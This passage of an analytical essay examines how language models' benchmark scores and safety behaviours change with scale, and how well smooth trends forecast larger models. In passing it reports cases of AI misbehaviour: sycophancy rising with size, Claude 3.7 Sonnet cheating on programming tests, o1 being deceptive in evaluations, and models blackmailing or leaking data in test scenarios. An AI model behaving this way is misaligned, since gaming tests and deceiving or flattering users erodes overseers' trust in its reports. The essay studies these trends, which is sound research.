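The first term of the Brier score is the calibration error, and the second shrinks as the model approaches perfect accuracy. Suppose a small model is 60% confident and right 60% of the time, while a larger one is 95% confident and right 90% of the time. The small model is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. The larger model is overconfident by five points but has a lower, and therefore better, Brier score of 0.0025 + 0.09 = 0.0925. The same change would count as a reversal in a study that used calibration error and as a large improvement in one that used the Brier score.

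In Ren and colleagues' data, Brier scores had a 0.96 correlation with accuracy, while a measure of only calibration error had a correlation of just 0.20. So more accurate models were not clearly better calibrated, but they weren't worse either.

HELM, by Liang and colleagues, measures more than accuracy, so it is a natural place to look for a larger count. However, there seems to be no published count of how often its calibration, bias or toxicity scores get worse as models within a family grow. McKenzie and colleagues note that HELM discusses trends with scale without mentioning the possibility of inverse scaling.

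### Truthfulness improved and sycophancy did not

Larger GPT-3 models did worse on TruthfulQA, but the trend has since reversed. In Ren and colleagues' comparison, scores on the benchmark's multiple-choice version correlated with capability at 0.81 among chat models and 0.70 among base models, which have not been trained as assistants.

Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, found the same direction within one family. Canale tested seven base models from the Qwen2.5 family, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on three kinds of behaviour with two answer options per item:

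| Behaviour | Smallest model | Largest model | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a false answer on TruthfulQA | 53% | 12% | Better |
| Agreeing with a view the user has just stated | 61% | 96% | Worse |
| Choosing a risky answer about power, survival, wealth or accepting correction | Between 37% and 48% at every size | | Roughly flat |

One of the three behaviours gets worse. Canale didn't check whether the models had seen the test questions in training, so some of the improvement on TruthfulQA, which has been public for years, may come from memorisation.

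The sycophancy result looks stronger than it is. Ren and colleagues and Canale both took their questions from a 2022 collection by Perez and colleagues, so their results are not independent. Canale's 2,000 sycophancy items come from only 55 distinct questions, each asked on behalf of many invented people. The increase was mostly on political questions, which often have no agreed right answer. A model that adapts to a user's politics may be flattering them, but it may also have a greater ability to pick up on context.

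A behaviour that worsens as models grow may not be hard to correct. Canale fine-tuned the models to give the same answer whether or not the user had stated a view. In two of three runs, the 72-billion-parameter model reached the target after 128 to 256 training examples, about as many as the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models needed. The third run took far longer. The trend in models without this training is therefore weak evidence about the assistants that developers release.

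Canale also sorted earlier findings on how risks change with scale into seven categories, such as jailbreaks and deception. In five of the seven, some findings show risk rising with scale and others show it falling. This count doesn't measure prevalence either, because researchers are more likely to publish a surprising trend, and most of the comparisons used only two to five model sizes. *EvalSafetyGap*, a 2026 survey, similarly describes the trend for sycophancy as dependent on the setting, with model family, training data and test design as possible explanations.

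### Results from newer models

On some recent safety tests, larger models do clearly worse than smaller ones. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), Google's Gemma 3 models gave unsafe answers 6.2% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 8.6% at 4 billion, 15.6% at 12 billion and 14.5% at 27 billion. The larger models often began with an ethical warning and then supplied the harmful content anyway. In one example, the 27-billion-parameter model gave step-by-step advice on manipulating a colleague, while the smallest model refused.

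The effect of model size can also reverse from one generation to the next. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) compared sycophancy in Google's Gemini models. In generation 2.5, the larger Pro model was more sycophantic than Flash (1.94 against 1.71 on the test's scale). In generation 3.0, Pro was slightly less sycophantic (1.46 against 1.53). Both models improved between the generations, so changes in training made more difference than the gap in size.

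Other tests give mixed results. *FORTIS* (2026) tests whether AI agents use more privileges than a job requires. No step up in size within a model family improved results in every setting, and one step made them worse in every setting. *SafeRBench* (2025), which tests models that reason before answering, found that the DeepSeek and Qwen3 models became consistently safer with size. But it also reports that beyond some size, models can become overly helpful and treat harmful requests as legitimate, which would make the curve of safety against size an inverted U.

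A score that rises slowly as models grow is easy to mistake for one that falls. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 18 open models on planning tasks for robots, and all three of its measures rose with model size. The share of safe plans rose a little less than half as fast as the share of workable ones. A separate measure of safety awareness stayed between 38% and 57% and rose only a sixth as fast. Larger models looked safer mostly because more of their plans worked. The gap between planning ability and safety widened, which may be worrying.

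These five studies can't be pooled into a single rate. They use different units, most cover only a few model families, and papers are more likely to discuss scale separately when a test shows an alarming trend.

### Behaviour and ability in the same models

A fairer comparison would run both kinds of test on the same families. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, provide some data for this, although they were asking a different question, namely whether safety benchmarks for AI agents agree with each other. Their table covers 18 models, including four families with more than one size: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Amazon's Nova (Lite and Pro), GPT-4o (mini and full) and GPT-4.1 (nano, mini and full). Assuming that the names reflect size, this gives six pairs per test:

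| Test | What earns a high score | Pairs in which the smaller model did better |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Answering graduate-level science questions | 0 of 6 |
| R-Judge | Telling safe records of an agent's actions from unsafe ones | 2 of 6 |
| AgentHarm | Completing less of a harmful task | 2 of 6 |
| InjecAgent | Ignoring commands planted in the data an agent reads | 3 of 6, and one tie |

The smaller model did better in 7 of 18 safety comparisons (39%) and in none of the six ability comparisons, which all used GPQA. This difference could be luck, because if the seven cases were spread at random over all 24 comparisons, there would be a 9% chance that none fell on GPQA. The comparisons also overlap, and some gaps are tiny. For example, Nova Lite beat Nova Pro by 0.76 to 0.75 on AgentHarm, a test with 44 tasks.

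The choice of score also affects the count. The R-Judge row uses balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe records. Scoring models only on how often they recognise safe records as safe would raise the count from two pairs to four.

An agent can also score well on AgentHarm by attempting a harmful task and failing, because the score is based on how much of the task it completes. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model had the best score of all 18 models. It may have refused more often, or it may just have been bad at the tasks. If it was bad at the tasks, a larger model's lower score reflects greater ability more than a greater tendency to attempt harmful tasks.

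Wang and colleagues found that a correlation seen in a small sample of models can disappear when more are tested. With seven models, the correlation between AgentHarm and one R-Judge score was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off, but with 18 models it was 0.02. They also tested whether more capable models were more likely to blackmail someone or leak information in fictional scenarios. Across 21 models, the correlation between capability and safe behaviour was −0.44, so more capable models tended to behave less safely, but 21 models is still a small sample.

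Reversals are probably more common in behaviour tests than in ability tests. The bias tasks on BIG-bench, the sycophancy results and the comparison above all support this. A plausible reason is that training on human text rewards a model for imitating people's prejudices and flattery as well as their knowledge. But the size of the difference is unknown. A reliable estimate would need a fixed list of behaviour tests, a decision, made before anyone sees the scores, about which direction counts as bad, and several model families with at least four or five sizes each.

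## How well smooth trends have predicted larger models

A forecast is a harder test of smooth scaling than a plot of past scores, because the forecaster has to choose a curve before seeing the larger model's result. Several teams have fitted curves to small models' scores and compared the predictions with the scores of models trained with many times the compute. The predictions were close for averages and for some familiar benchmarks, but sometimes far off for individual tasks. These tests did not include most of the tasks known to scale irregularly.

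### Two routes from compute to a score

The two-step method first predicts a model's loss, usually with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and the other constants come from fitting small models. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain however large the model and its training data became. A second curve, also fitted to small models, then converts the loss into a score. The direct method skips the loss and fits the score to training compute.

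The two-step method can use information from models that still score near chance, because their loss is already falling. But any error in the first step carries over to the second. This matters little when predicting an average over many tasks. With the constants given earlier for models trained on C4, and a loss of 2.5, a 0.7% error in the predicted loss shifts the predicted average error rate by about 0.4 percentage points.

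Forecast error can be absolute, meaning the gap in percentage points between the predicted and actual scores, or relative, meaning that gap divided by the actual value. If a model scores 80% and the forecast was 78%, the absolute error is 2 points. The relative error is 2.5% of the accuracy but 10% of the error rate, since the model got only 20% of the items wrong. Papers differ on which they report, so their percentages are often not comparable.

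### A close forecast of an average

Gadre and colleagues fitted their two-step forecast to six models, the largest of which had 1.4 billion parameters. They then predicted the average error rate over 17 tasks for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, which used more than 20 times as much compute as the six together. For the version trained on RedPajama, the relative error was 0.05%. Single tasks were much harder to predict:

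| Relative error in the predicted error rate | C4 | RedPajama | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easier part | 29.0% | 5.2% | 26.1% |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 15.0% | 14.4% | 16.6% |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 16.8% | 8.4% | 1.9% |
| HellaSwag | 79.6% | 25.7% | 82.0% |
| Average over 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |

An 80% error is very large. If the true error rate was 30%, the forecast would have been either 54% or 6%.

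The averages look surprisingly accurate given these errors on individual tasks. If errors this large were typical and cancelled only at random, the average would usually be off by several percent. Either luck helped, or the tasks missing from the table were much easier to predict. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens, the average was off by 3.6%, which is probably a better guide to the method's accuracy than 0.05%.

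The forecast also depended heavily on the largest of the six models. Removing it raised the error from 0.05% to 10.64%. The largest remaining model had 411 million parameters, so the forecast had to cover a roughly 280-fold increase in compute instead of a 24-fold one.

The filter that picked these 17 tasks from the recount's list of 46 also favoured a smooth result. It required at least one small model to score well above chance, which removed many tasks whose scores were still flat at small sizes, including those that might later jump. Gadre and colleagues report that including tasks such as MMLU doesn't invalidate their results, but this is limited reassurance because a task that stays near chance adds an almost constant, easily predicted amount to the average until it starts to improve.

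### Why an average stays smooth when single tasks fall

Suppose moving up one model size raises scores by 3 points on average, but the gain varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 5 points. Some of this variation could be noise, and some could have real causes, such as a wrong option gaining probability faster than the right one. If the gains follow a bell curve, the score on any one task has a 27% chance of falling.

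For an average over n tasks, the standard deviation of the gain is

5 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n),

where ρ is the correlation between the gains on any two tasks. The table gives the chance that the average falls:

| Tasks in the average | Unrelated gains (ρ = 0) | Related gains (ρ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 27% |
| 4 | 12% | 17% |
| 17 | 0.7% | 11% |
| 46 | Under 0.01% | 10% |

With 17 unrelated tasks, four or five would fall at a typical step, and the average would still rise more than 99% of the time. A forecast of the average can therefore be accurate even when scores on single tasks often fall. Averaging smooths out these drops less when tasks tend to fall together, as they might if a larger model had a bad training run or handled one answer format poorly.

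### A ladder of small models

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tried to predict the scores of two OLMo 2 models on individual tasks. One model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, and the other had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 5 trillion. They based the predictions on 16 small models, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with four lengths of training for each size. Training all the small models used less than 1% of the compute of the two larger models combined.

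Instead of general pretraining loss, the first step predicts a "task loss", which measures how badly a model predicts the text of the right answers. The second step turns it into accuracy with an S-shaped curve. These are the relative errors in accuracy after both steps:

| Benchmark | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.7% |
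| HellaSwag | 1.4% | 2.5% |
| SIQA | 2.0% | 2.7% |
| CommonsenseQA | 4.2% | 4.7% |
| ARC, easier part | 9.4% | 11.4% |
| OpenBookQA | 10.6% | 7.8% |
| ARC, harder part | 16.9% | 17.5% |

On the first four benchmarks, the forecasts were within 2 percentage points for both targets. Across all eight, the average error was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger. These are good results, given that the larger target used about 200 times the compute of the biggest ladder model. On ARC, where the errors were large, the target models did better than forecast, so these were not reversals.

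Replacing task loss with loss on ordinary web text cut the prediction error on the harder part of ARC from 16.9% to 1.4% for the 7-billion-parameter target model, but raised the error on MMLU from 0.7% to 5.0% for the larger target model. A forecaster would have to choose between the two measures before seeing the target model's score.

Results from small models can help identify which forecasts are less reliable. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much a 1-billion-parameter model's task loss varied over its last ten checkpoints. Across ten tasks, this variation correlated at 0.82 with the error in the accuracy forecast for the 7-billion-parameter target model.

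Bhagia and colleagues left two of those ten tasks, BoolQ and Winogrande (a test of ambiguous pronouns), out of the main results because they judged them too noisy. The final forecast for BoolQ was off by only 1.8%, although the first step missed by 11.4% and the second by 4.3%. The two errors happened to offset each other, so one accurate forecast doesn't show that the method worked.

The answer format also made prediction easier. The team scored models by which answer text they gave the highest probability, rather than asking them to name a lettered option. Models can't reliably answer with letters until they have several billion parameters, so scores on the lettered version of MMLU would have been flat across the entire ladder of models. The small prediction error on MMLU therefore doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the jump on the lettered version, which earlier researchers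 called emergent.

### Straight from compute to accuracy

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, by a team at Apple, is a direct reply to researchers who consider benchmark scores unpredictable. The team trained models with up to 17 billion parameters and kept the number of training tokens per parameter fixed at 20. Its law has two constants for each benchmark, A and α:

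−log Q = A/C^α

C is training compute, and Q is accuracy rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and Q rises towards 1. If Q is 20% at one level of compute and 40% at ten times that level, the law predicts 59% after another tenfold increase and 74% after one more. It gives 6% at a tenth of the first level, so the curve is S-shaped.

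The team fitted the law to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ operations and predicted models with up to 6.7 times as much. For comparison, it made the same forecasts with a formula that has six constants and allows the curve to bend once. The average misses, in percentage points, were:

| Benchmark | Two constants | Six constants, one bend |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| ARC, harder part | 0.68 | 1.55 |
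| Winogrande | 1.19 | 3.63 |
| PIQA | 1.51 | 0.87 |
| LBPP (programming) | 1.54 | 0.66 |
| WebQS (factual questions) | 1.66 | 0.33 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 1.71 | 2.93 |
| ARC, easier part | 1.86 | 5.55 |
| LAMBADA | 2.58 | 0.43 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 2.59 | 4.24 |
| HellaSwag | 2.98 | 1.73 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 5.59 | 8.07 |
| **Average** | **2.03** | **2.54** |

A two-point miss is small if the score changes a lot over the same range. On the invented curve above, 6.7 times the compute would raise a score from 40% to 56%, so the typical miss would be about an eighth of the 16-point gain.

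But none of the twelve benchmarks comes from BIG-bench or the Inverse Scaling Prize, and none tests behaviour such as bias or sycophancy. The twelve also exclude MMLU, BoolQ and CommonsenseQA, whose curves changed between projects in the recount. The paper acknowledges that mixtures like BIG-bench can look step-like or non-monotonic. It makes a strong case that many established benchmarks scale smoothly when the training recipe stays fixed, which is compatible with the recount's finding that only 39% of a broader list was predictable.

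The team fitted the law only to runs that scored at least five points above chance, so small models near chance also had little influence on it. Forecasts became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which differed between tasks. Models trained only on C4 stayed near chance on code and mathematics, so scores that rise smoothly with one training mixture can stay flat with another.

The law also can't represent a falling score, because A and α must be positive. Bhagia and colleagues built in a similar assumption by adding an artificial data point with zero loss and 100% accuracy, which makes every fitted curve eventually rise. With either method, a falling score could show up only as a forecast that was too high.

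The Apple team found the direct method more accurate than the two-step one, with average relative errors of 2.0% against 6.4% to 6.7%. The 2.0% probably covers only multiple-choice benchmarks, since the average for all twelve benchmarks was 4.7%. But when Bhagia and colleagues predicted accuracy from model and data size in one step, they missed by more than 30 points on average. Their models varied in how long they had trained, and they extrapolated much further. A second Apple formula, with separate terms for size and data, missed by 1.8 points on average across models with varied training lengths, so mixed lengths alone probably don't explain the larger errors. These results don't show which method is better for long extrapolations.

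### Filling gaps is easier than extrapolating

The neural network that Ye and colleagues trained on BIG-bench results did well mostly by filling gaps between known scores. Their data contained 56,143 results from 51 models, and the training data often included the same model's score on the same task with a different number of worked examples. Predicting a score with two examples is fairly easy if the scores with one and three are known.

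The typical error was still just under five percentage points, which is larger than many of the score changes between neighbouring model sizes. A network can therefore explain nearly all the variance by learning which tasks are hard and which models are good, yet still wrongly predict whether a score rises or falls from one size to the next. Larger models' scores were also harder to predict, even when Ye and colleagues trained the network on equal numbers of results from each size group.

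Even if the trend is a perfectly straight line, predictions become less reliable the further they extend beyond the largest model measured. For example, if a line is fitted to scores from three evenly spaced model sizes, and each score contains noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the line's standard error is 1.2 points at the middle size, 3.1 points one step beyond the largest model, and 4.4 points two steps beyond it. These figures don't account for the possibility that the trend bends.

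*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem with pretraining loss, which is usually much smoother than benchmark scores. The researchers studied models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied settings such as the learning rate. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each model size, they saw no trend in the best loss. With 64 combinations, a trend appeared but extrapolated poorly, and they needed 256 to predict larger models accurately. Insufficient tuning may therefore explain some apparent failures of scaling in small models.

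Even after this work, trends fitted to separate samples of training runs agreed near the data and then drifted apart. The main cause was the irreducible loss, which small models barely constrain. Two invented formulas show the effect, with compute measured in multiples of the smallest model's:

| Compute | 1.5 + 2.0/C^0.30 | 1.0 + 2.5/C^0.22 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 2.50 | 2.51 |
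| 100 | 2.00 | 1.91 |
| 1,000 | 1.75 | 1.55 |
| 10,000 | 1.63 | 1.33 |

No realistic experiment that stopped at 10 could distinguish these formulas. In a comparison of two model designs, the predicted winner depended on the assumption about irreducible loss. One design stayed ahead if both had the same irreducible loss, but the other eventually overtook it if the two values could differ. Lourie and colleagues therefore recommend relying on the trend near the data and treating distant predictions with caution. They are more pessimistic about experiments that change the training data, because models with equal loss may then differ in ability, and benchmark scores are not reliable enough to use in place of loss.

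### Formulas that allow bends

If simple laws fail because real curves bend, a more flexible formula might predict better. Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026) propose one in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*. It joins several trends smoothly, can change direction, and can take in several quantities at once, such as model size, data and learning rate. They report that it extrapolates considerably more accurately than earlier formulas.

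To produce a change of direction, the formula adds a falling term to a rising one. For example, let a model's error rate in percent be

y = 40/√x + 2√x,

where x is scale. At scales of 1, 2 and 4, the error rate is 42%, 31% and 24%. It reaches its lowest point, 18%, at a scale of 20 and is back at 24% by 100. A simple power law through the first and third points would predict an error rate of 6.5% at 100.

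The flexible formula could fit this curve exactly, but a forecaster would still need evidence of the rising term. At the smallest scale, that term contributes only 2 of the 42 points, which ordinary noise could hide. A formula that allows for bends doesn't by itself predict where an unseen bend will be. Caballero and colleagues mainly use curves that change direction to model overfitting and the effect of settings such as the learning rate, which can be too high or too low. Their success there doesn't show that the formula can predict a fall in benchmark scores as models grow.

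The extra constants also don't consistently improve accuracy. In the Apple comparison, the formula with one bend was more accurate on six benchmarks and the simpler law on the other six.

In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) predicted task scores with a neural network instead of a fixed formula. They trained it on the score histories of language models, using 66 tasks and 144 training runs. The network predicts the rest of a new run's scores from the first 20% of the run. Its predictions were off by 1.99 points on average, compared with 3.56 for an S-shaped curve, even though the researchers gave that curve the true future loss. On BoolQ, however, the network's error was 5.3 points, compared with 7.0 for guessing the average score from the training data.

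The network also gives a range for each forecast, which is valuable for irregular tasks, where a single predicted number can be misleading. The ranges meant to contain 80% of later scores contained 77.6%, so its uncertainty estimates were about right. Hu and colleagues tested the network on models of up to 12 billion parameters, larger than any it had learned from. But it was always given scores from the start of each model's own training run, so it can't yet forecast scores for a model whose training hasn't begun.

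### A smooth trend can also break by speeding up

OpenAI's pretraining loss declined slowly and steadily for several years, then fell much faster. Cotra, Denain and their co-author Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to it, with a break in February 2026. The logarithm of perplexity fell by 0.022 a year before the break and by 0.156 a year after it. Extending the first line by nine months would have predicted a fall of about 0.017. The second line fell by 0.117 over the same period, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate.

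These lines plot loss against time, so the relationship between loss and compute may have stayed smooth throughout while OpenAI increased compute faster or found better training methods. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the delayed improvements then arrived together. If so, the faster rate may be temporary, and extending the new line could overestimate progress, as extending the old one underestimated it.

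Even with a perfect forecast of loss, forecasters would still need to predict scores from it. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, as Anthropic's chief science officer points out (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*), but that training rewards a model for good answers and can greatly improve its scores. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A curve fitted to models like GPT-4o would have badly underestimated o3's score.

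Combined benchmark scores have also begun to rise faster. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks, began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several trends by how well they predicted data left out of the fit, and found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. A straight line fitted to scores from before the change would have underestimated later ones, even though the best score never fell.

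## What a low rate of reversal can support

Imagine that larger models have done steadily better on some property a developer cares about, such as refusing harmful requests. Scores fall overall on only 2.4% of BIG-bench tasks, so it is tempting to conclude that this property will keep improving too. Written out, the argument has three premises:

1. In large suites, scores rarely fall as models grow.
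2. The property resembles the tasks in those suites.
3. The next increase in scale resembles the increases already observed.

If all three hold, a property that has improved smoothly so far will probably keep improving.

### Researchers who expect trends to hold

The fullest published argument of this kind is about sudden jumps rather than falls. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assumes that general AI capabilities will "scale fairly smoothly and predictably" with computation, research effort and data. It gives four reasons: large jumps have been rare in the history of technology; averages over many AI benchmarks have not jumped; scores on narrow tasks sometimes jump, but almost never from chance to above 90% in one step; and the proposed mechanisms for future jumps look unlikely.

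If this is right, developers can prepare for the abilities they foresee in the next models rather than for arbitrarily powerful ones. This approach can still work if there are some surprises, as long as they are infrequent, stay confined to narrow abilities and don't take a model from incapable to reliable at once. DeepMind's researchers found only a few jumps that large. They give two examples, GPT-3 on a set of mathematical word problems and GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect, and each followed a roughly tenfold or greater increase in training compute.

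The computer scientist Andrew Ng is more optimistic. In his 2024 letter *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI’s Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*, he expects harmful abilities such as deception to grow gradually, leaving "plenty of time to spot issues in advance" if developers keep testing. He relies on the finding that all-or-nothing metrics can make steady progress look sudden. That finding explains some past jumps, but to spot issues early, someone must also be tracking the right gradual measure at the time.

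Two statements from 2026 concern alignment, or how well models do what people intend. Boaz Barak writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that "as models become more capable, they are also more aligned". Barak also sees reason to hope that models will continue to show little sign of scheming, but thinks alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike of Anthropic expects automated alignment researchers to arrive through many small improvements to existing models, so that safeguards can develop step by step alongside them.

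None of these researchers relies on a count of falling scores. The three-premise argument therefore needs support that their statements don't supply.

### What "rarely" covers

A rate can look low or high depending on what is counted. Much of the historical evidence about jumps comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), which examined 38 technological trends such as bridge spans and flight speeds. It calls a discontinuity large if a single advance equaled at least 100 years of progress at the previous rate. Large, clear discontinuities made up 1.4% of new data points, but 32% of the trends had at least one.

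These figures are compatible because a long trend has many points at which a jump can occur. If each new data point has an independent 1.4% chance of being a jump, a trend with 27 new points has about a 32% chance of containing at least one. AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain discontinuities, so it treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends.

The low rate on BIG-bench also covers only falls in score, so it doesn't count the sudden rises on the 67 emergent tasks. Falls may be all that matters to a company that wants to know whether a larger model will translate worse than its current one. Someone watching for a dangerous ability worries instead about sudden rises, which this rate doesn't measure.

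Even for direction, the relevant rate is the share of rising curves that later turn down, because the argument is about properties that have improved so far. The 2.4% figure doesn't measure this. Suppose that in a suite of 100 tasks, scores on two fall throughout and scores on 60 rise up to the largest model tested. If three of those 60 drop at the next size, the relevant rate is 5%, which can't be calculated from the two that always fell. The BIG-bench tally can't provide this rate because it had no category for curves that rise and then fall.

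If scores on a task have risen with model size so far, a later fall is plausibly less likely than it would be for an arbitrary task. But a short run of improvement is only weak evidence, and most model families have only a few sizes.

### Which tasks the property resembles

Any property belongs to many classes, and the rate of reversal differs between them. For example, a test of whether a model flatters its users is a multiple-choice task, a behaviour test and a test on which imitating people can lead to bad answers. Multiple-choice tasks in general suites suggest a rate of a few percent, while published behaviour tests suggest a much higher one. Philosophers and statisticians call the problem of choosing a class the reference-class problem, and the frequencies within each class can't resolve it.

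There may be very few tasks that closely resemble the property being forecast, so a rate based only on them can be imprecise. If scores fell on two of six such tests, the estimated rate would be 33%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 70%. A broader set of tasks would give a more precise rate, but the added tasks may be irrelevant to the property.

In *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, Roth and Tolbert argue that statistical tools can reduce the problem when someone makes many forecasts at once, though the tools can't solve it for an individual case. A developer who forecasts hundreds of scaling curves could check whether reversals occurred about as often as predicted in overlapping groups, such as bias tests and short tests, and then correct the forecasts. This would help little with a new property that isn't closely related to any of those already forecast.

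The best defence of the resemblance premise is that one general factor drives many scores. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* cites a finding by Ruan and colleagues that three components explain most of the variation in eight standard benchmarks across many model families. The main component rises smoothly with compute over five orders of magnitude. A property that depends mostly on this general factor should rise smoothly too.

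Some properties depend only weakly on model scale. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, for example, reports that safety awareness barely improved as planning ability grew. A modest opposing influence could have turned that small gain into a decline.

The direction can also depend on how the property is defined. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that when the same outputs are scored both ways, more capable models make better forecasts under the Brier score but worse ones under the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which judges a whole probability distribution. The paper attributes the reversal to overcommitment and says it persists in frontier models.

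A small example shows how this can happen. CRPS adds up the squared gaps behind the Brier score over every possible threshold, and lower is better for both. Two models forecast a price that turns out to be 140:

| Forecast | Chance given to "above 100" | Brier score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere from 80 to 160, all equally likely | 75% | 0.06 | 11.7 |
| Exactly 110, with certainty | 100% | 0 | 30 |

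The overconfident model is perfect on the yes-or-no question but more than twice as bad as the other model on the full forecast. If larger models behave more like it, "forecasting ability" improves with scale on one measure and declines on the other, so it has no single reversal rate.

### Beyond the sizes already tested

A count covers only the range of models behind it. The BIG-bench labels stop at 540 billion parameters, and the recount of 46 tasks stops far below that. Even a constant risk would add up beyond those limits. If a rising curve had a 2% chance of turning down with each tenfold increase in compute, the chance over five such increases would be

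1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

There is no guarantee that the risk would stay constant, either.

The vision-language study seems to support the opposite conclusion, because reversals there became rarer as the gap between model sizes widened. Part of the reason may be that true gains add up over several steps in size while the noise in each comparison stays the same. If the true gain is 3 points per step and the standard error of a comparison is 5 points, noise makes the larger model look worse in 27% of comparisons between models one step apart. That rate falls to 12% for models two steps apart, where the true gain is 6 points, and to 4% for models three steps apart.

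A low rate of reversal is encouraging for someone replacing a small model with a much larger one that already exists. It is weaker evidence about models that nobody has built, because the calculation assumes that each further step brings another gain, which is what the third premise has to establish.

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, has argued that people should expect qualitative surprises as AI systems grow. One example is "grokking", in which a small network fits its training data perfectly after 1,000 steps but fails on new examples until it has trained for far longer. Steinhardt also points out that four major shifts in AI occurred around 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and that extending this trend would predict more frequent breaks in other trends.

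Steinhardt concedes that the four cases probably suffer from selection and recency bias. Like the winners of the Inverse Scaling Prize, they are striking examples from an unknown total, so they can't be used to calculate a rate. They do show that broad changes have happened before, and that anyone arguing from past regularity has to count them. Steinhardt also accepts that empirical findings often hold surprisingly far beyond the original data.

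Changes in training methods can matter more than size. Leike describes worrying behaviour in early models trained heavily with reinforcement learning. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to cheat on programming tests, and OpenAI's o1 was often deceptive in evaluations. Anthropic then measured alignment with automated audits, in which one AI model tries to provoke misbehaviour and another judges the result. Successive Claude models did better on these audits between May and November 2025. Leike calls the audits very imperfect, but other tests and users' impressions agreed with them.

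According to Leike, simple interventions caused much of this progress. Anthropic added training material aimed at one group of harmful behaviours, and those behaviours fell to essentially zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. This is good evidence that people can correct a bad trend. It also means that the improvement didn't come from scale alone, so expecting it to continue assumes that developers will keep noticing and fixing problems. Leike warns that current methods won't work in the same way once people can no longer understand what models are doing.

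### Seeing a change in advance

Extrapolating trends would be safer if there were some warning before scores jumped or changed direction. Ethan Perez, an organiser of the Inverse Scaling Prize, and co-authors have argued that such warnings may be possible. On seven BIG-bench tasks where scores rose sharply at some model size, the probability that models gave to the right answer had already been rising smoothly. A steady rise in the probability of a worrying behaviour could therefore be a warning before any model displays it. They expect such trends to help predict whether a behaviour will appear, but not exactly when.

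Critics replied that the evidence covers only tasks where scores jumped. If the probability of the right answer rises just as smoothly on tasks where scores stay flat, the rise does not predict a jump. A behaviour can also become more probable only because larger models write more coherent text of every kind. If the probability of a harmful reply rises from 0.1% to 0.2% while that of a harmless one rises from 1% to 4%, the harmful reply becomes twice as probable, but its share of their combined probability falls from 9% to 5%.

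A later paper, *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), makes a more testable prediction. Snell and colleagues trained small models further on the target task, which makes the ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. They measured how this shift depends on the amount of extra training data, and used the relationship to estimate where the ability would appear without extra training. In some cases they could do this using models trained with a quarter of the compute at which the ability appears.

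Advance notice of four times the compute is useful, but many released models are further apart than that. The largest GPT-3 model is about 13 times the size of the second largest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, describes internal changes that precede an ability. For example, attention patterns that track sentence structure appear before grammatical skill improves. Such changes could serve as early signs for anyone who knew which ones to look for.

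All of this work is about abilities that appear as models grow. To predict a fall in multiple-choice accuracy, a tester would instead have to check whether a wrong option is gaining probability faster than the right one.

### Thirty properties at once

A developer usually cares about many properties, and a low rate for each one can still make it likely that at least one falls. With n independent properties that each have probability p of a reversal,

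P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each property reverses independently at the BIG-bench rate of 5 in 210, or about 2.4%, the chance that at least one reverses is 21% for ten properties, 51% for 30 and 91% for 100. These chances apply across a range of model sizes like the one used to assign the BIG-bench labels, not to each new model.

The chance of at least one reversal among 30 properties depends heavily on the rate. The formula gives 26% at the low end of the BIG-bench interval (about 1%) and 82% at the high end (about 5.5%). If the properties were behaviour tests with a rate of 10%, the chance would be 96%.

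Independence is also doubtful, since one flawed training run or one change in the training data could lower several scores together. The next table keeps the 2.4% rate for every property but divides the 30 into groups whose scores always fall together:

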